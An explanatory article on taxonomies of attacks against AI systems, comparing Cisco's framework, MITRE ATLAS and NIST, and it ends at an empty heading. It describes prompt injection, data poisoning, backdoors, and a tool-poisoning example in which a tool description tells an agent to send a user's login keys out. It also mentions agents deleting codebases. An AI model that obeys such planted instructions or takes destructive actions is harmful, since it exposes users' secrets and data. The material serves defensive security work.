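# Lifecycle taxonomies of AI system compromise and how they are used

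## What is a lifecycle taxonomy of AI system compromise?

A lifecycle taxonomy of AI system compromise is a structured list of ways to break into, corrupt, disable or take over an AI system, covering the stages from data collection to operation or retirement. Security teams use these lists to plan defences, test systems and describe attacks to one another. Publishers include the US non-profit MITRE, with its ATLAS knowledge base, and the networking company Cisco. The format was first used in defending ordinary computer networks, where analysts began to study an intrusion as a series of steps rather than a single event.

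### An AI system and its stages

A model is the part of an AI system that turns inputs into outputs, using numerical parameters learned from data. The AI system is the model plus its data, software, tools, infrastructure and users. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025), a survey from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, treats the AI as one component of a larger system. Once deployed, the AI sits among sensors, data stores and other software. Much of that system comes from outside the organisation that runs it. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025), in joint guidance with agencies from seven other countries, lists the parts of this AI supply chain as training data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and third-party services.

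Suppose an insurer wants an AI assistant that reads claims and drafts replies. In the data stage, developers collect text, label some of it, and buy or download the rest. In training, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters until its outputs fit the data. The insurer would almost certainly start from a model that somebody else had trained. Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower dataset, here the insurer's old claims. In packaging and distribution, the model's maker saves the parameters to a file and uploads it to a sharing platform, perhaps after compressing the model to run on cheaper hardware. During integration and deployment, the insurer's engineers connect the model to the claims database and the email system and decide what it may do there. Operation is the period when the assistant is in use. By then it may be an agent, meaning an AI system that takes actions through tools,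 often in many steps without a person approving each. At retirement, the insurer deletes the model, the data and the configuration, or hands them to someone else. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, has a separate principle for this stage because transferring a model or dataset can also transfer its security problems.

There is no agreed way to divide the lifecycle into phases. ETSI uses five: design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), use only two for predictive models, training and deployment. They also point out that an attack that makes a system unavailable can begin in training, although its victims usually feel the effects after deployment.

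The sequence can also loop back. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025) presents an architecture, drawn up at Japan's AI Safety Institute, in which data from operation flows back into fine-tuning. Someone who can only send messages to the insurer's assistant might therefore, in principle, influence its next round of training.

### What counts as compromise

Computer security traditionally protects confidentiality, integrity and availability. An AI system is compromised when any part of it loses one of these properties or is no longer under authorised control.

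Confidentiality fails when information reaches someone who should not have it. Smith and Ingram describe how researchers in 2015 reconstructed recognisable faces from a facial recognition model. Integrity fails when data or behaviour departs from what the owner intended, as when researchers added faint noise to a photograph of a school bus and a model labelled it an ostrich. An attacker can damage availability by sending a model inputs that use up computing time and leave other users waiting. Authorised control fails when a system acts for someone its operator never authorised, as when an agent with access to a command terminal runs an attacker's code.

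Treating control as separate from the traditional three properties is useful in practice because an agent can follow an outsider's instructions while its model, stored data and software all remain exactly as the owner installed them. Kiribuchi and colleagues use only the traditional three, however, and the terminal example could be classed under integrity.

Five kinds of attack come up again and again in this field:

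- *Data poisoning* is the alteration of training or reference data so that a model behaves as an attacker wants. An attacker might, for instance, relabel malicious files as harmless in the training data of a malware detector.
- A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour in a model that a chosen trigger activates. In one experiment a small yellow square on a stop sign caused a model to classify it as a speed limit sign.
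- *Prompt injection* is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is indirect when the text arrives in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email.
- *Model theft* is the copying of a model's parameters or abilities without the owner's permission. The thief may take the file itself or, in what researchers call model extraction, query the model many times and reconstruct it from the answers.
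- A *malicious dependency* is a harmful package among the outside software that an AI system needs in order to run. In late 2022 attackers uploaded one called torchtriton, the name of a genuine component of the AI library PyTorch, and a standard installation tool fetched the fake.

### Where the format comes from

US military targeting doctrine describes a "kill chain" of six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. It is called a chain because one failed step stops the whole process. *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, by Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin of the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin, applied the idea to intrusions into computer networks, drawing on attacks the company had observed from 2004 to 2010. Its intrusion kill chain has seven phases in a fixed order. The intruder researches targets (reconnaissance), hides hostile code in a file such as a PDF (weaponization),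 sends it (delivery), gets it to run (exploitation), implants software for remote access (installation), opens a channel back to their own server (command and control), and only then steals or damages anything (actions on objectives).

The attraction for defenders is that they need to break only one link to stop an attack. Hutchins and colleagues illustrate this with three attempts by a single adversary. In December the defenders blocked the delivery and discovered a previously unknown exploit. By March the intruders had changed their packaging and delivery route and got past the December defences, but they reused the exploit. By June the defenders had measures in place at every phase from weaponization to command and control. At least one measure worked each time. Three attempts are too few to establish how often a single measure is enough, and the March attempt shows that an intruder can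 change the step on which a defence depends.

MITRE's ATT&CK, a catalogue of intruders' behaviour, is more detailed. Strom, Applebaum and colleagues (2018), in *MITRE ATT&CK*, trace it to exercises on a live part of MITRE's network, in which one team imitated known intruders and another tried to detect them. Both teams needed the same names for what the intruders did. MITRE created the first version in September 2013, mainly for Windows networks, and the public release in May 2015 had 96 techniques under 9 tactics.

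Suppose an intruder inside a company network wants login details. That goal, "credential access", is the tactic. The technique is the general method, here copying ("dumping") credentials from the operating system. A sub-technique is a narrower variant, such as reading them from the memory of LSASS, a Windows process that handles logins. The procedure is exactly how someone did it. Strom and colleagues give the example of the hacking group APT28 using PowerShell, a Windows scripting tool, to inject code into LSASS and scrape its memory. One procedure can combine several techniques, so an analyst who records only the password theft leaves out the scripting and the code injection.

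Unlike the phases of the kill chain, ATT&CK's tactics have no fixed order. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that intruders change their goals as they go, and that a given intrusion may not involve every tactic. Most entries are based on public reports of real intrusions, and some draw on research into new techniques that closely resemble what intruders already do. Each technique's entry includes an identifier, a description, the tactics the technique serves, recorded examples, and advice on detection and mitigation. Some entries list no mitigation, because there may be no known way to stop the technique.

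### Why ordinary software security does not suffice

An AI system is software, and most of what protects software protects it too. The Australian Signals Directorate advises that every existing consideration for new software, systems and datasets still applies. Smith and Ingram argue that, for an attacker who already has access to a network, a conventional cyberattack on the AI component is often more practical than the mathematical attacks in the academic literature. Pickle, a common file format for models, can run code as it loads, so opening a Pickle file from a stranger carries the same risk as running any unknown program. Safer formats, scanning and testing on an isolated machine are familiar remedies.

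The familiar remedies fail when the problem is in what a model has learned. A checksum, a short code that changes if anyone alters a file, can confirm that the insurer downloaded exactly what the publisher released. But if the model had been trained on poisoned data before release, the checksum would still match. There is also no faulty line of code to patch, because a backdoor lies in the model's parameters, and the model performs normally until the trigger appears. ETSI expects that developers will discover poisoned data after training, if at all.

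A conventional program can usually keep commands apart from data, but a language model receives both as text, and the insurer cannot simply block text. Smith and Ingram think the flexibility of natural language makes attacks made through text hard to predict.

Vassilev and colleagues contrast machine learning with modern cryptography, which often relies on algorithms that are provably secure under stated conditions. Widely used machine learning algorithms have no comparable proofs, and some theoretical results show limits on what common mitigations can achieve. Developers therefore adopt many defences because they appear to work, and a new attack may defeat them.

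Vassilev and colleagues cover only attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning and leave attacks on the surrounding platform to ordinary cybersecurity taxonomies. This division is sensible for a research field but suits a lifecycle taxonomy less well, because an intruder can combine both kinds of attack. For example, an intruder could use a fake software package to gain access to the training data, then poison that data to plant a backdoor.

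### Taxonomies, control catalogues, incident databases and risk standards

People often confuse a taxonomy of attacks with three other kinds of document. The model file that runs hostile code when loaded appears in a different form in each.

A taxonomy of attacks names the method and groups it with related methods; Kiribuchi and colleagues list it under "code injection". A catalogue of controls, such as ETSI's standard, lists measures that people should take. One ETSI provision requires developers to publish cryptographic hashes for the model components they share, so that recipients can check that a component is genuine. A database of incidents records particular events, such as the discovery by investigators in early 2024 of more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. A risk management standard, such as NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, sets out how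 an organisation weighs its risks and decides what to do about them. The insurer might use one to decide whether staff may load outside models at all, and who is responsible if they do.

Real documents overlap in what they cover. ATT&CK includes mitigations and recorded cases, and Vassilev and colleagues discuss defences at length. But they decline to recommend how much risk an organisation should tolerate because, they say, this depends on its circumstances, and it could not be determined from a list of attacks. The consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) suggests using ATLAS alongside control frameworks such as Google's SAIF. It argues that teams without a shared vocabulary overlook security risks or reduce them to box-ticking, though this is a practitioner's impression rather than a measured result.

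### Three senses of coverage

Organisations report how much of a taxonomy they "cover", a word with at least three meanings. Classification coverage is the share of incidents for which a taxonomy has a fitting category. Mitigation coverage is the share of listed techniques for which an organisation has at least one relevant measure. Implementation coverage is the share of the known ways of performing one technique that a defence can detect.

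A defender can cover a large share of techniques but only a few of the procedures used to carry out each one. Strom and colleagues give the example of an intruder who runs ipconfig, a Windows command that displays network settings, to learn how a network is set up. A company that logs every use of ipconfig has some coverage of that technique, but it will still miss an intruder who gets the same details through PowerShell. Raising an alarm at each use of ipconfig would not help much, since technicians routinely run it for legitimate reasons. Strom and colleagues consider it unrealistic to expect coverage of every technique. They say the same of covering every procedure within a technique, because defenders often cannot know all the procedures in advance.

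## What does a framework for the whole lifecycle list?

Cisco released its Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework in December 2025. Cisco wanted one list for the whole lifecycle, covering attacks on models, agents and the AI supply chain as well as harmful outputs such as hate speech. Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025) call it "the most comprehensive AI threat taxonomy to date" in *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*.

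The framework comes from Cisco, which sells AI security. Its launch post, *The New Baseline for AI Security*, describes the framework as "vendor-agnostic" and also as part of AI Defense, Cisco's product for protecting AI systems. By February 2026 AI Defense was mapping to the framework, according to Help Net Security's *Cisco enhances security for enterprise AI adoption* (2026). Cisco therefore gains if customers learn to describe their risks in the terms its product uses. This is a reason to check Cisco's claims about the list against its entries, though it does not make the list wrong.

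### Objectives, techniques and sub-techniques

The framework has four levels. The top level contains 19 objectives, Cisco's term for what MITRE calls tactics, including goal hijacking, model theft and availability abuse. The next two levels contain 40 techniques and 112 sub-techniques. The numbering follows these levels, so AISubtech-3.1.2 is the second sub-technique of the first technique under objective 3.

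Chang and colleagues do not count the fourth level, procedures, because there are too many and they change too fast. Examples include Base64 and ROT13, two ways of encoding text that an attacker can use to disguise a forbidden request. A company whose filter recognises Base64 could mark the sub-technique for disguised requests as covered and still miss requests written in ROT13. Cisco's counts therefore cannot be used to measure how many procedures a company's defences cover.

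Chang and colleagues describe objectives as the "why" of an attack and techniques as the "how", but several of the 19 objectives are themselves a "how". Jailbreaking, which means getting a model to ignore its safety rules, is objective OB-002, yet in the report's example an attacker jailbreaks a model to obtain hate speech or malware. Supply chain compromise is a way to get into a system. "Multi-Modal / Cross-Modal Risks" refers to the kinds of input involved, such as images combined with text. This matters because Cisco expects executives to set priorities by objective. An insurer's board can say how much it fears a leak of customers' medical details, but would struggle to do the same for multi-modal risks.

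### One branch from top to bottom

Objective OB-003, "Masquerading / Obfuscation / Impersonation", has one technique, AITech-3.1, which has the same name. Only the two sub-techniques add useful detail.

In identity obfuscation, an attacker disguises who is acting. They might alter an agent's metadata so that the agent appears to belong to an administrator, then use it to open restricted data. In trusted agent spoofing, the attacker poses as an agent or service that others already trust. Chang and colleagues describe an attacker who registers a tool under the name of a genuine one, "database_query", and gives it a higher priority. Agents that try to query the database then reach the attacker's tool, which can steal data or change the queries. The procedure would be the exact code and settings that the attacker used.

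This level of detail would help the insurer with the claims assistant, because an engineer can check whether two tools share a name but can't act on a term as vague as "impersonation".

Classifying the attack is harder. The attacker wanted data, which suggests OB-008, "Data Privacy Violations". Judging by their names, the sub-techniques "Namespace Collision", "Tool Shadowing" and "Dependency Name Squatting (Tools / Servers)" would also fit, but they belong to three other objectives. Two careful analysts could therefore file the same event under different objectives, and a tally of incidents by objective would then partly reflect the analysts' habits.

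Chang and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem when they say that techniques often support several objectives, although each is listed under only one. Detection evasion is listed under supply chain compromise, for example, but they say it helps with nearly all the other objectives. Listing each technique once keeps the numbering simple and avoids double counting, but a reader who looks only under the objective they fear will miss techniques that Cisco lists elsewhere. For instance, prompt injection that spreads between agents can give an attacker extra privileges, but it is listed under goal hijacking.

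### The supply chain list

Supply chain compromise is one of the 19 objectives, and Cisco also has a separate, more detailed list of supply chain threats. Each threat on it links to entries in the main taxonomy and comes with the relevant file types, warning signs, a severity and a suggested mitigation. There are four groups:

- *File formats* (seven threat types). These are dangers inside the files that an organisation downloads. They include code that runs when a file loads, the problem with Pickle files, and programs hidden in an archive. Another is the Lambda layer, a component of models built with the Keras library that can contain arbitrary Python code.
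- *Model tampering* (five types). Here the attacker changes what the model has learned, by poisoning training data, falsifying labels or altering the parameters directly. The group also includes malicious adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters that developers attach to a finished model to specialise it.
- *Dependencies and distribution* (five types). The attacker gets at the model through other software or through the channel that delivers it. They might publish a package whose name is one letter away from a popular one, compromise a download site, or swap files in the automated pipeline that builds a release.
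- *Runtime* (supposedly five types). This group covers what happens once the compromised component is running, such as unauthorised access to the system, theft of the model and tampering with logs.

The runtime group actually lists six types. The stated total of 22 depends on counting them as five, so the list has 23 entries.

A more serious problem is that the runtime group mostly describes consequences, while the other three groups describe causes. If the insurer opens a malicious Pickle file, the event belongs under file formats because of how the attack worked, and under runtime because loading the file executed code. An investigator might want both entries, but anyone counting incidents would have to choose one or risk counting the event twice.

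### Threats to the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting a model to outside tools and data. A program called an MCP server provides the tools, and the model reads a description of each one to work out when and how to use it. An attacker who controls a description can therefore include instructions that the model will read.

Chang and colleagues list 14 types of MCP threat. Three mislead the model into making harmful or unintended tool calls, and three involve malicious tools that replace or imitate trusted ones. Four give an attacker access to files, internal services or secrets. The remaining four run hidden code where the tools operate.

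*AI Security at Cisco and Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework*, a conference presentation (Chang, 2026), shows the list in use with a sample result from Cisco's open-source MCP Scanner. The description of the scanned tool, "repo_search", hides an instruction to read the folder where a user's login keys are normally stored and send the contents to an outside address. The scanner labels this "Tool Poisoning" (AISubtech-12.1.2) and rates it high in severity. A developer who had never heard of tool poisoning would get a name for the problem and suggested remedies, which include blocking the server, fixing the version in use and giving the tool only the permissions it needs.

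Even in this example, the objective's name and number don't match. The result lists the objective as "agentic supply chain compromise", which is number 9, but numbers it 12, which is "Action-Space and Integration Abuse".

Another taxonomy, *MCP-38*, divides the threats to the same protocol into 38 categories. One list may split what another treats as a single type, so the higher count does not necessarily mean that *MCP-38* covers more than Cisco's list. Cisco also lists 17 threats to A2A, which it describes as a protocol through which agents communicate with one another.

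### Harmful content and the case for including it

Cisco's 25 categories of harmful content fall into five groups. The largest group, safety harms and toxicity, has sixteen categories, ranging from child exploitation, terrorism and weapons to profanity. Malware and cyber abuse form a group on hacking. The integrity group has four categories, which are hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and unauthorised financial, legal and medical advice. Two categories cover intellectual property and confidential business data, and one covers private personal information.

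In the main taxonomy, all 25 are sub-techniques of a single technique, "Harmful Content", and make up more than a fifth of the 112 sub-techniques. Most are topics, such as animal abuse or hate speech, rather than methods of attack. Without them, Cisco's total is 87, which is the better figure to compare with the total of a purely security taxonomy.

The argument for one list is that attacks often involve both security and content. Cisco points out that an attack such as injecting instructions or corrupting training data often ends in harmful output. Chang and colleagues propose testing whether different jailbreaks can produce each kind of harmful content. Five jailbreak sub-techniques and 25 content categories make 125 combinations. A team that tried its jailbreaks only on requests for hate speech could miss one that works for malware. A combined list is also useful early in an investigation,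 when staff have seen a harmful answer but do not yet know whether an attacker caused it.

The idea predates December 2025. An earlier Cisco list, the *AI Security and Safety Taxonomy*, claimed to be the first to combine the two.

Harmful output often has no attacker behind it, as Chang and colleagues accept. If the insurer's assistant invents a policy clause, no attacker is pursuing a goal, so the entry for hallucinations has no place in a hierarchy that starts from attackers' goals. Hallucinations also need a different remedy, since better passwords would not stop the assistant from making things up.

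The framework also covers much less of safety than its title suggests. Cisco defines AI safety as helping to ensure that systems behave ethically, reliably, fairly, transparently and in line with human values, but the safety part of the taxonomy lists only kinds of content. When Chang, Anderson and colleagues announced that Cisco would contribute to AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, they mentioned agents deleting codebases as an example of AI failure. None of the 25 categories describes that action. Combining security with content safety is still useful for testing, but it leaves out much of what can go wrong with an agent.

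### Where to find data poisoning and backdoors

Chang and colleagues name five stages of the lifecycle: data collection and curation, training and validation, deployment and integration, runtime operations, and incident response and remediation. "Lifecycle-aware" means that the framework includes threats from across these stages, not that readers can look threats up by stage. No entry in the report's full list has a stage label. The online version, Cisco's *Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework*, also arranges entries by attacker objective and technique.

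Suppose the insurer's engineers are about to fine-tune a model on old claims and want to know what could go wrong. They would find "Training Data Poisoning" (AITech-6.1) under "Feedback Loop Manipulation". This is an odd place for it, because a feedback loop exists when a system learns from reactions to its own output, and an attacker can poison data long before the system has produced any.

The sub-techniques do not help much. Two concern reinforcement, in which a model learns from rewards, and the third is "Knowledge Base Poisoning". A knowledge base is usually a collection of documents that a finished system consults, so changing it can alter the system's answers without any training. No sub-technique is named for the simplest case, planting bad examples in a model's training data. Chang files training datasets under knowledge base poisoning, which settles the classification for Cisco's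 own scanner, but a newcomer would not guess this. The engineers would also need "Corrupted Third-Party Data", which is listed under sabotage.

Backdoors are AISubtech-9.2.2, under "Detection Evasion" within "Supply Chain Compromise". This placement has some logic, because a backdoor stays hidden until its trigger appears and may arrive in a downloaded model. But concealment is not a backdoor's purpose, and an employee of the insurer could plant one during fine-tuning without any outside supplier. Chang's cross-references to NIST's taxonomy do not narrow the search, because NIST's "backdoor poisoning" corresponds to Cisco's entries for code execution, backdoors and malicious packages.

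Arranging threats by objective helps a manager decide which outcomes matter most, and it avoids assigning an attack to one stage when it begins in training and does its damage after deployment. But it works poorly for people responsible for a particular stage. The engineers would do better to start with the supply chain list, which groups poisoning, false labels and backdoors under model tampering. Adding a stage label to every entry in the main taxonomy would solve most of the problem without changing its structure.

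### Identifiers with two meanings

Some identifiers have one meaning in the report's full list and another in its main text or in Chang's presentation.

| Identifier | In the report's full list | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| OB-002 | Jailbreak | Data theft (report's main text) |
| OB-005 | Persistence | System manipulation (report's main text) |
| AITech-1.3 | Goal manipulation | Multi-agent prompt injection (report's main text) |
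| AITech-7.3 | Data source abuse and manipulation | Token source manipulation (report's main text) |
| 9.1.3 | Unauthorised network access | Code obfuscation (presentation) |
| 12.1.1 | Parameter manipulation | Tool abuse (presentation) |

The OB-005 mismatch could mislead readers. Chang and colleagues suggest that "System Manipulation (OB-005)" is relevant to the article on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in the European Union's AI Act. A compliance officer who looked up OB-005 would instead find persistence, which covers ways for an attacker to keep a foothold in an agent's memory or configuration. The identifier 9.1.3 is worse because both of its meanings appear in the same presentation.

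The full list also has a numbering error. Model inversion, the reconstruction of training data from a model, appears as "AITech-10.2.1", which combines the prefix of a technique with the number of a sub-technique. The list has 39 other techniques and 111 other sub-techniques, so the published totals of 40 and 112 must count this entry as both.

These errors make the identifiers less useful for one of their main purposes, letting organisations exchange reports without explaining every term, though they don't make any attack harder to understand. If one company reports "9.1.3" and means network access, another may search its systems for obfuscated code. Cisco may have corrected some of the errors since, because the report refers readers to the online taxonomy for the latest entries and the company promises regular updates. Until the numbering is stable, it is safer to record an entry's name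 and the taxonomy's version date along with the number.

### Cisco's comparison with its rivals

Chang and colleagues rate the framework against four alternatives on seven dimensions. In the table, "NIST" means the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, and "Industry" means guidelines from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google. OWASP is a foundation that publishes lists of the ten most prominent risks to AI applications and agents.

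| Framework | Rated "Yes" | Rated "Partial" | Rated "No" |
|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE ATLAS | AI security | Lifecycle scope; supply chain | Content safety; multiple agents and tools; multiple kinds of input; unified integration |
| NIST | Lifecycle scope | The other six | None |
| OWASP | AI security | Lifecycle scope; multiple agents and tools; supply chain | Content safety; multiple kinds of input; unified integration |
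| Industry | None | The other six | Unified integration |
| Cisco | All seven | None | None |

Cisco gives itself a "Yes" in all seven of its ratings and gives the alternatives a "Yes" in three of their 28. Chang presented the table unchanged in February 2026.

Cisco chose the table's dimensions. Four of them (content safety, lifecycle scope, multiple agents and multiple kinds of input) are among the framework's five design principles, so the table largely measures how closely other people's work resembles Cisco's plan. Another dimension, "Unified integration", nearly describes the framework itself. The report also gives no rule for telling "Partial" from "Yes".

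Some of the ratings look generous. Cisco gives itself a "Yes" for lifecycle scope, although the entries have no stage labels. It also gives itself a "Yes" for multiple kinds of input. The report mentions humanoid robots and autonomous vehicles as possible uses, but the objective for sensor and physical attacks contains only one technique, with one sub-technique. "Yes" appears to mean that the list includes something on the subject, however little.

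Different dimensions would have produced a different winner. Chang and colleagues criticise ATLAS for relying on documented attacks instead of looking ahead, but a security team with a limited budget may well prefer documented attacks. Cisco says its objectives range from patterns already observed to feasible attacks not seen outside research. The report's full list does not mark which are which, so a reader cannot tell from it whether a technique such as "Fusion Payload Split" has ever harmed anyone. Cisco would probably not have received a "Yes" on a dimension for evidence of real attacks.

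Cisco says it helped develop the NIST, MITRE and OWASP documents in the table. That makes its comparison better informed, but not independent. The coverage of the launch was not independent either. Axios' *Cisco lays out new framework for securing AI* (2025), based on news that Cisco shared with the site first, repeated as fact the claim that current frameworks miss many threats unique to AI. The table is best read as a list of what Cisco set out to include. It contains no evidence that the framework classifies incidents more reliably than other frameworks or leads to better defences.

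### Controls still to come

Chang and colleagues say that each objective can map to controls that prevent an attack, detect it or correct the damage, but that the first release does not cover these controls comprehensively. The MCP and supply chain lists go further and give mitigations alongside their threats. For much of the main taxonomy, the report names an attack without giving a defence. The report criticises ATLAS for a similar gap, saying it does not prescribe controls.

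Cisco's later work on AIUC-1 is a step towards filling that gap. In the announcement, Chang and colleagues match direct prompt injection (AITech-1.1) to three requirements in the standard: third-party testing, detection of hostile input, and real-time input filtering. Detection and filtering act on an attack as it happens, while testing only reveals a weakness that somebody must then fix. The announcement covers only this technique, as an example, but Cisco promises a detailed document covering the rest of the framework.

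## How do the other main frameworks divide the same ground?

Cisco arranges its taxonomy by the attacker's objective. The other main frameworks cover much of the same ground but organize it differently. MITRE's ATLAS groups attacks by the attacker's tactics, and NIST's taxonomy sorts them by the kind of AI system, the attacker's aim and the learning stage. OWASP ranks risks by priority. Google's Secure AI Framework (SAIF) ties risks to components and to the party responsible for them, while the European standard ETSI EN 304 223 groups security principles by lifecycle phase. The most recent framework, *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues, 2026), divides the lifecycle into 32 stages.

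The order of a list affects what a reader can find quickly, as the search for data poisoning in Cisco's list showed. ATLAS, which is organized by tactic, suits an investigator who discovers a stolen password, because the theft is one of the attacker's steps and gives the investigator a place to start.

### ATLAS and the attacker's tactics

MITRE built the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix with Microsoft and other partners in 2020 and relaunched it as ATLAS in 2021, according to *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide from the security training company CyberDefenders. MITRE modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK and describes the two as complementary.

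The ATLAS matrix has one column for each tactic, with its techniques listed underneath. The release of 27 May 2026 has 16 tactics and 101 techniques (MITRE, 2026). Fourteen of the tactics come from ATT&CK, including initial access, persistence (keeping a foothold) and exfiltration (getting stolen data out). ATT&CK's tactic names still apply because an intruder moving through a network towards an AI system behaves much like any other intruder.

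The two tactics specific to AI are AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging. Access ranges from querying a public service to holding all of the model's parameters, and the level of access limits what else the attacker can do. Staging means preparing the attack, such as by training a copy of the model to practise on.

CyberDefenders illustrates both with a 2020 exercise at Microsoft. A red team, which attacks its own organisation's systems to find weaknesses, targeted an internal model that allocated cloud computing resources. The team queried the model and used the answers to build a working copy. It then searched for inputs that the copy mishandled, and those inputs made the real model approve requests it should have refused. The team never touched the code. ATT&CK alone would not have given an analyst names for the most important steps.

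Each ATLAS technique has an identifier, a description, mitigations and case studies. PromptRiskDB, a website that republishes ATLAS entries, also shows lifecycle stages next to the mitigations. For instance, it lists "Validate AI Model" under both model evaluation and monitoring and maintenance. The insurer's engineers can therefore look up defences by lifecycle stage, even though the attacks are grouped by the attacker's tactics.

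The columns of the ATLAS matrix do not follow the order of an AI system's lifecycle. For example, CyberDefenders gives a poisoned dataset as an example of persistence. Poisoned data affects a model during training, yet the persistence column comes after the one for gaining access to a finished model. ATLAS also does not cover the system's retirement, as Batzolis and colleagues point out.

An ATLAS case study describes one event as a sequence of techniques, so a team can check at each step whether it would have noticed anything. MITRE bases ATLAS on realistic demonstrations by red teams as well as on observed attacks, and the Microsoft exercise is one of the case studies. So CyberDefenders' description of the case studies as real attacks on real systems is misleading, and the number of case studies is not a count of attacks by real adversaries.

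### Three levels of evidence

In September 2025 MITRE added a label that separates the two kinds of evidence. "Technique maturity", as MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines it, has three levels:

- *Feasible*: researchers have shown that the technique works in a research or academic setting.
- *Demonstrated*: a red team exercise or a demonstration has shown that it is effective on a realistic AI-enabled system.
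- *Realized*: a threat actor has used it in a real incident against an AI-enabled system.

Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that MITRE later added a filter to the matrix so users can separate emerging threats from mature ones. A team with little time can start with the realized techniques, but it can't do this with Cisco's list, which has no such labels.

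However, MITRE's definition of "realized" requires only one incident, so a technique that one attacker used once has the same label as one that criminals use every day. The label also doesn't measure how much damage the technique caused. A low rating can reflect a lack of public reporting, because companies do not publish every attack they suffer. A technique labeled "feasible" may therefore have been used in real attacks that MITRE has no evidence of.

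### How ATLAS has grown

ATLAS grew by about half between September 2025 and May 2026.

| | September 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tactics | 15 | 16 |
| Techniques | 66 | 101 |
| Sub-techniques | 46 | about 69 |
| Mitigations | 26 | 35 |
| Case studies | 33 | 57 |

The September figures and the May totals for tactics and techniques come from MITRE. CyberDefenders counts 57 case studies and about 170 techniques and sub-techniques combined. Subtracting the techniques leaves about 69 sub-techniques. The figure for mitigations comes from EC-Council, a certification body whose other totals match the May release.

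The number of mitigations grew by about a third, more slowly than the number of techniques. One mitigation can apply to many techniques, so the slower growth doesn't prove that defences are falling behind. A company measuring its mitigation coverage could see the percentage fall without having changed anything, because MITRE had added entries to the list.

The September 2025 release added fifteen techniques and sub-techniques that MITRE developed with the company Zenity, most of them about agents. One is "AI Agent Context Poisoning", with separate variants for an agent's memory and for a single conversation thread. Others cover changing an agent's configuration, finding out which tools it has, and using those tools to send data out. MITRE also renamed "LLM Plugin Compromise" to "AI Agent Tool Invocation".

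Zenity contributed five more techniques to the first update of 2026:

- *AI Service API*: the attacker uses a legitimate AI service as part of an attack, so that the traffic looks normal.
- *AI Agent Tool Credential Harvesting*: the attacker uses an agent's access to tools such as SharePoint, a Microsoft document store, to collect passwords and keys.
- *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning*: the attacker leaves malicious content where an agent's tools will retrieve it.
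- *AI Agent Clickbait*: a web page lures an agent that is browsing into clicking, downloading or running something.
- *Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation*: the attacker uses an agent's own tools to delete files.

A reported attack can lead to a new entry, as it did with the AI Service API technique. Researchers described SesameOp, a backdoor that received its commands through OpenAI's Assistants API, an interface for building AI assistants. MITRE recorded SesameOp as a case study, which inspired the more general technique.

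Zenity sells security for AI agents, so it benefits when a standard reference gives prominence to threats against them. Its researchers may also know the subject well. But ATLAS grows partly through contributors' submissions, so a rise in the number of agent techniques doesn't measure a rise in attacks on agents. The count also depends on how finely MITRE splits an idea into separate entries. Ten of the fifteen entries from September 2025 are three techniques and their variants.

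Zenity is one of many contributors. Since 2024, MITRE's Secure AI project has brought in sixteen organisations, including Microsoft, the security company CrowdStrike and the bank JPMorganChase. Cunningham and Dotter credit the project with helping to develop more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, more than 10 mitigations and more than 20 case studies.

MITRE also moved to monthly releases and began rapid investigations of new incidents, such as the *OpenClaw Investigation*, which covers an agent that acts across its users' systems. Version numbers changed from numbers like "5.0.0" to a year and month, as in "2026.05". Frequent releases keep ATLAS current, but they also make a company's internal mapping to it go out of date faster. Anyone who reports a coverage figure should say which release it refers to.

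### NIST and the kinds of attack

NIST published the current edition of its taxonomy on 24 March 2025, according to National Law Review's *NIST Finalizes Cyber Attack Guidance for Adversarial Machine Learning*. NIST separates predictive systems, which classify or forecast, from generative systems, which produce content such as text and images. Within each type, as Kiribuchi and colleagues explain, it groups attacks by objective, with headings for availability, integrity, privacy, misuse and supply chain attacks. It also takes into account the learning stage at which an attack happens and the attacker's knowledge and capabilities.

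Each attack has an identifier, and the main classes come with mitigations and a discussion of their limits. The 2025 edition added an index of these identifiers. Vassilev, presenting the edition, said the index would allow precise references and help companies build products that check compliance.

NIST covers attacks on learning in detail. Kiribuchi and colleagues count data poisoning as one attack, while NIST has five corresponding entries. Two of these are "clean-label" attacks, in which the attacker alters training examples without changing their labels. Checking whether the labels are correct will not reveal these attacks, so the separate entries help a person choose a defence.

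The lifecycle is much coarser, with only two phases for predictive models. Batzolis and colleagues object that readers can't use it to tell labelling from alignment or distribution, although different people carry out each.

Grouping attacks by objective also produces duplicates. Kiribuchi and colleagues found model poisoning under three identifiers (NISTAML.011, 026 and 051), and say "Indirect Prompt Injection" and "Misaligned Outputs" describe the same attack with different objectives. A company that searched its records for only one of the three identifiers could miss most of the relevant model poisoning cases.

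Kiribuchi and colleagues avoid this by sorting attacks into eleven types by technical method alone. Their "prompt injection" type covers six NIST entries, including leaking information from users' conversations and compromising connected resources. Their scheme is easier to learn and leaves analysts less room to disagree. But a tally of incidents under it would not show whether attackers had stolen conversations or taken over the systems connected to the model.

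On 9 November 2026, Vassilev and colleagues published a draft of a new edition under a new series number, SP 2400-102, with comments open until 18 December. The draft keeps the hierarchy of learning methods, lifecycle stages and attacker goals, and replaces "AI" with the US government's term "SI". The 2025 edition is the one to cite until NIST completes the new one.

### OWASP, Google and ETSI

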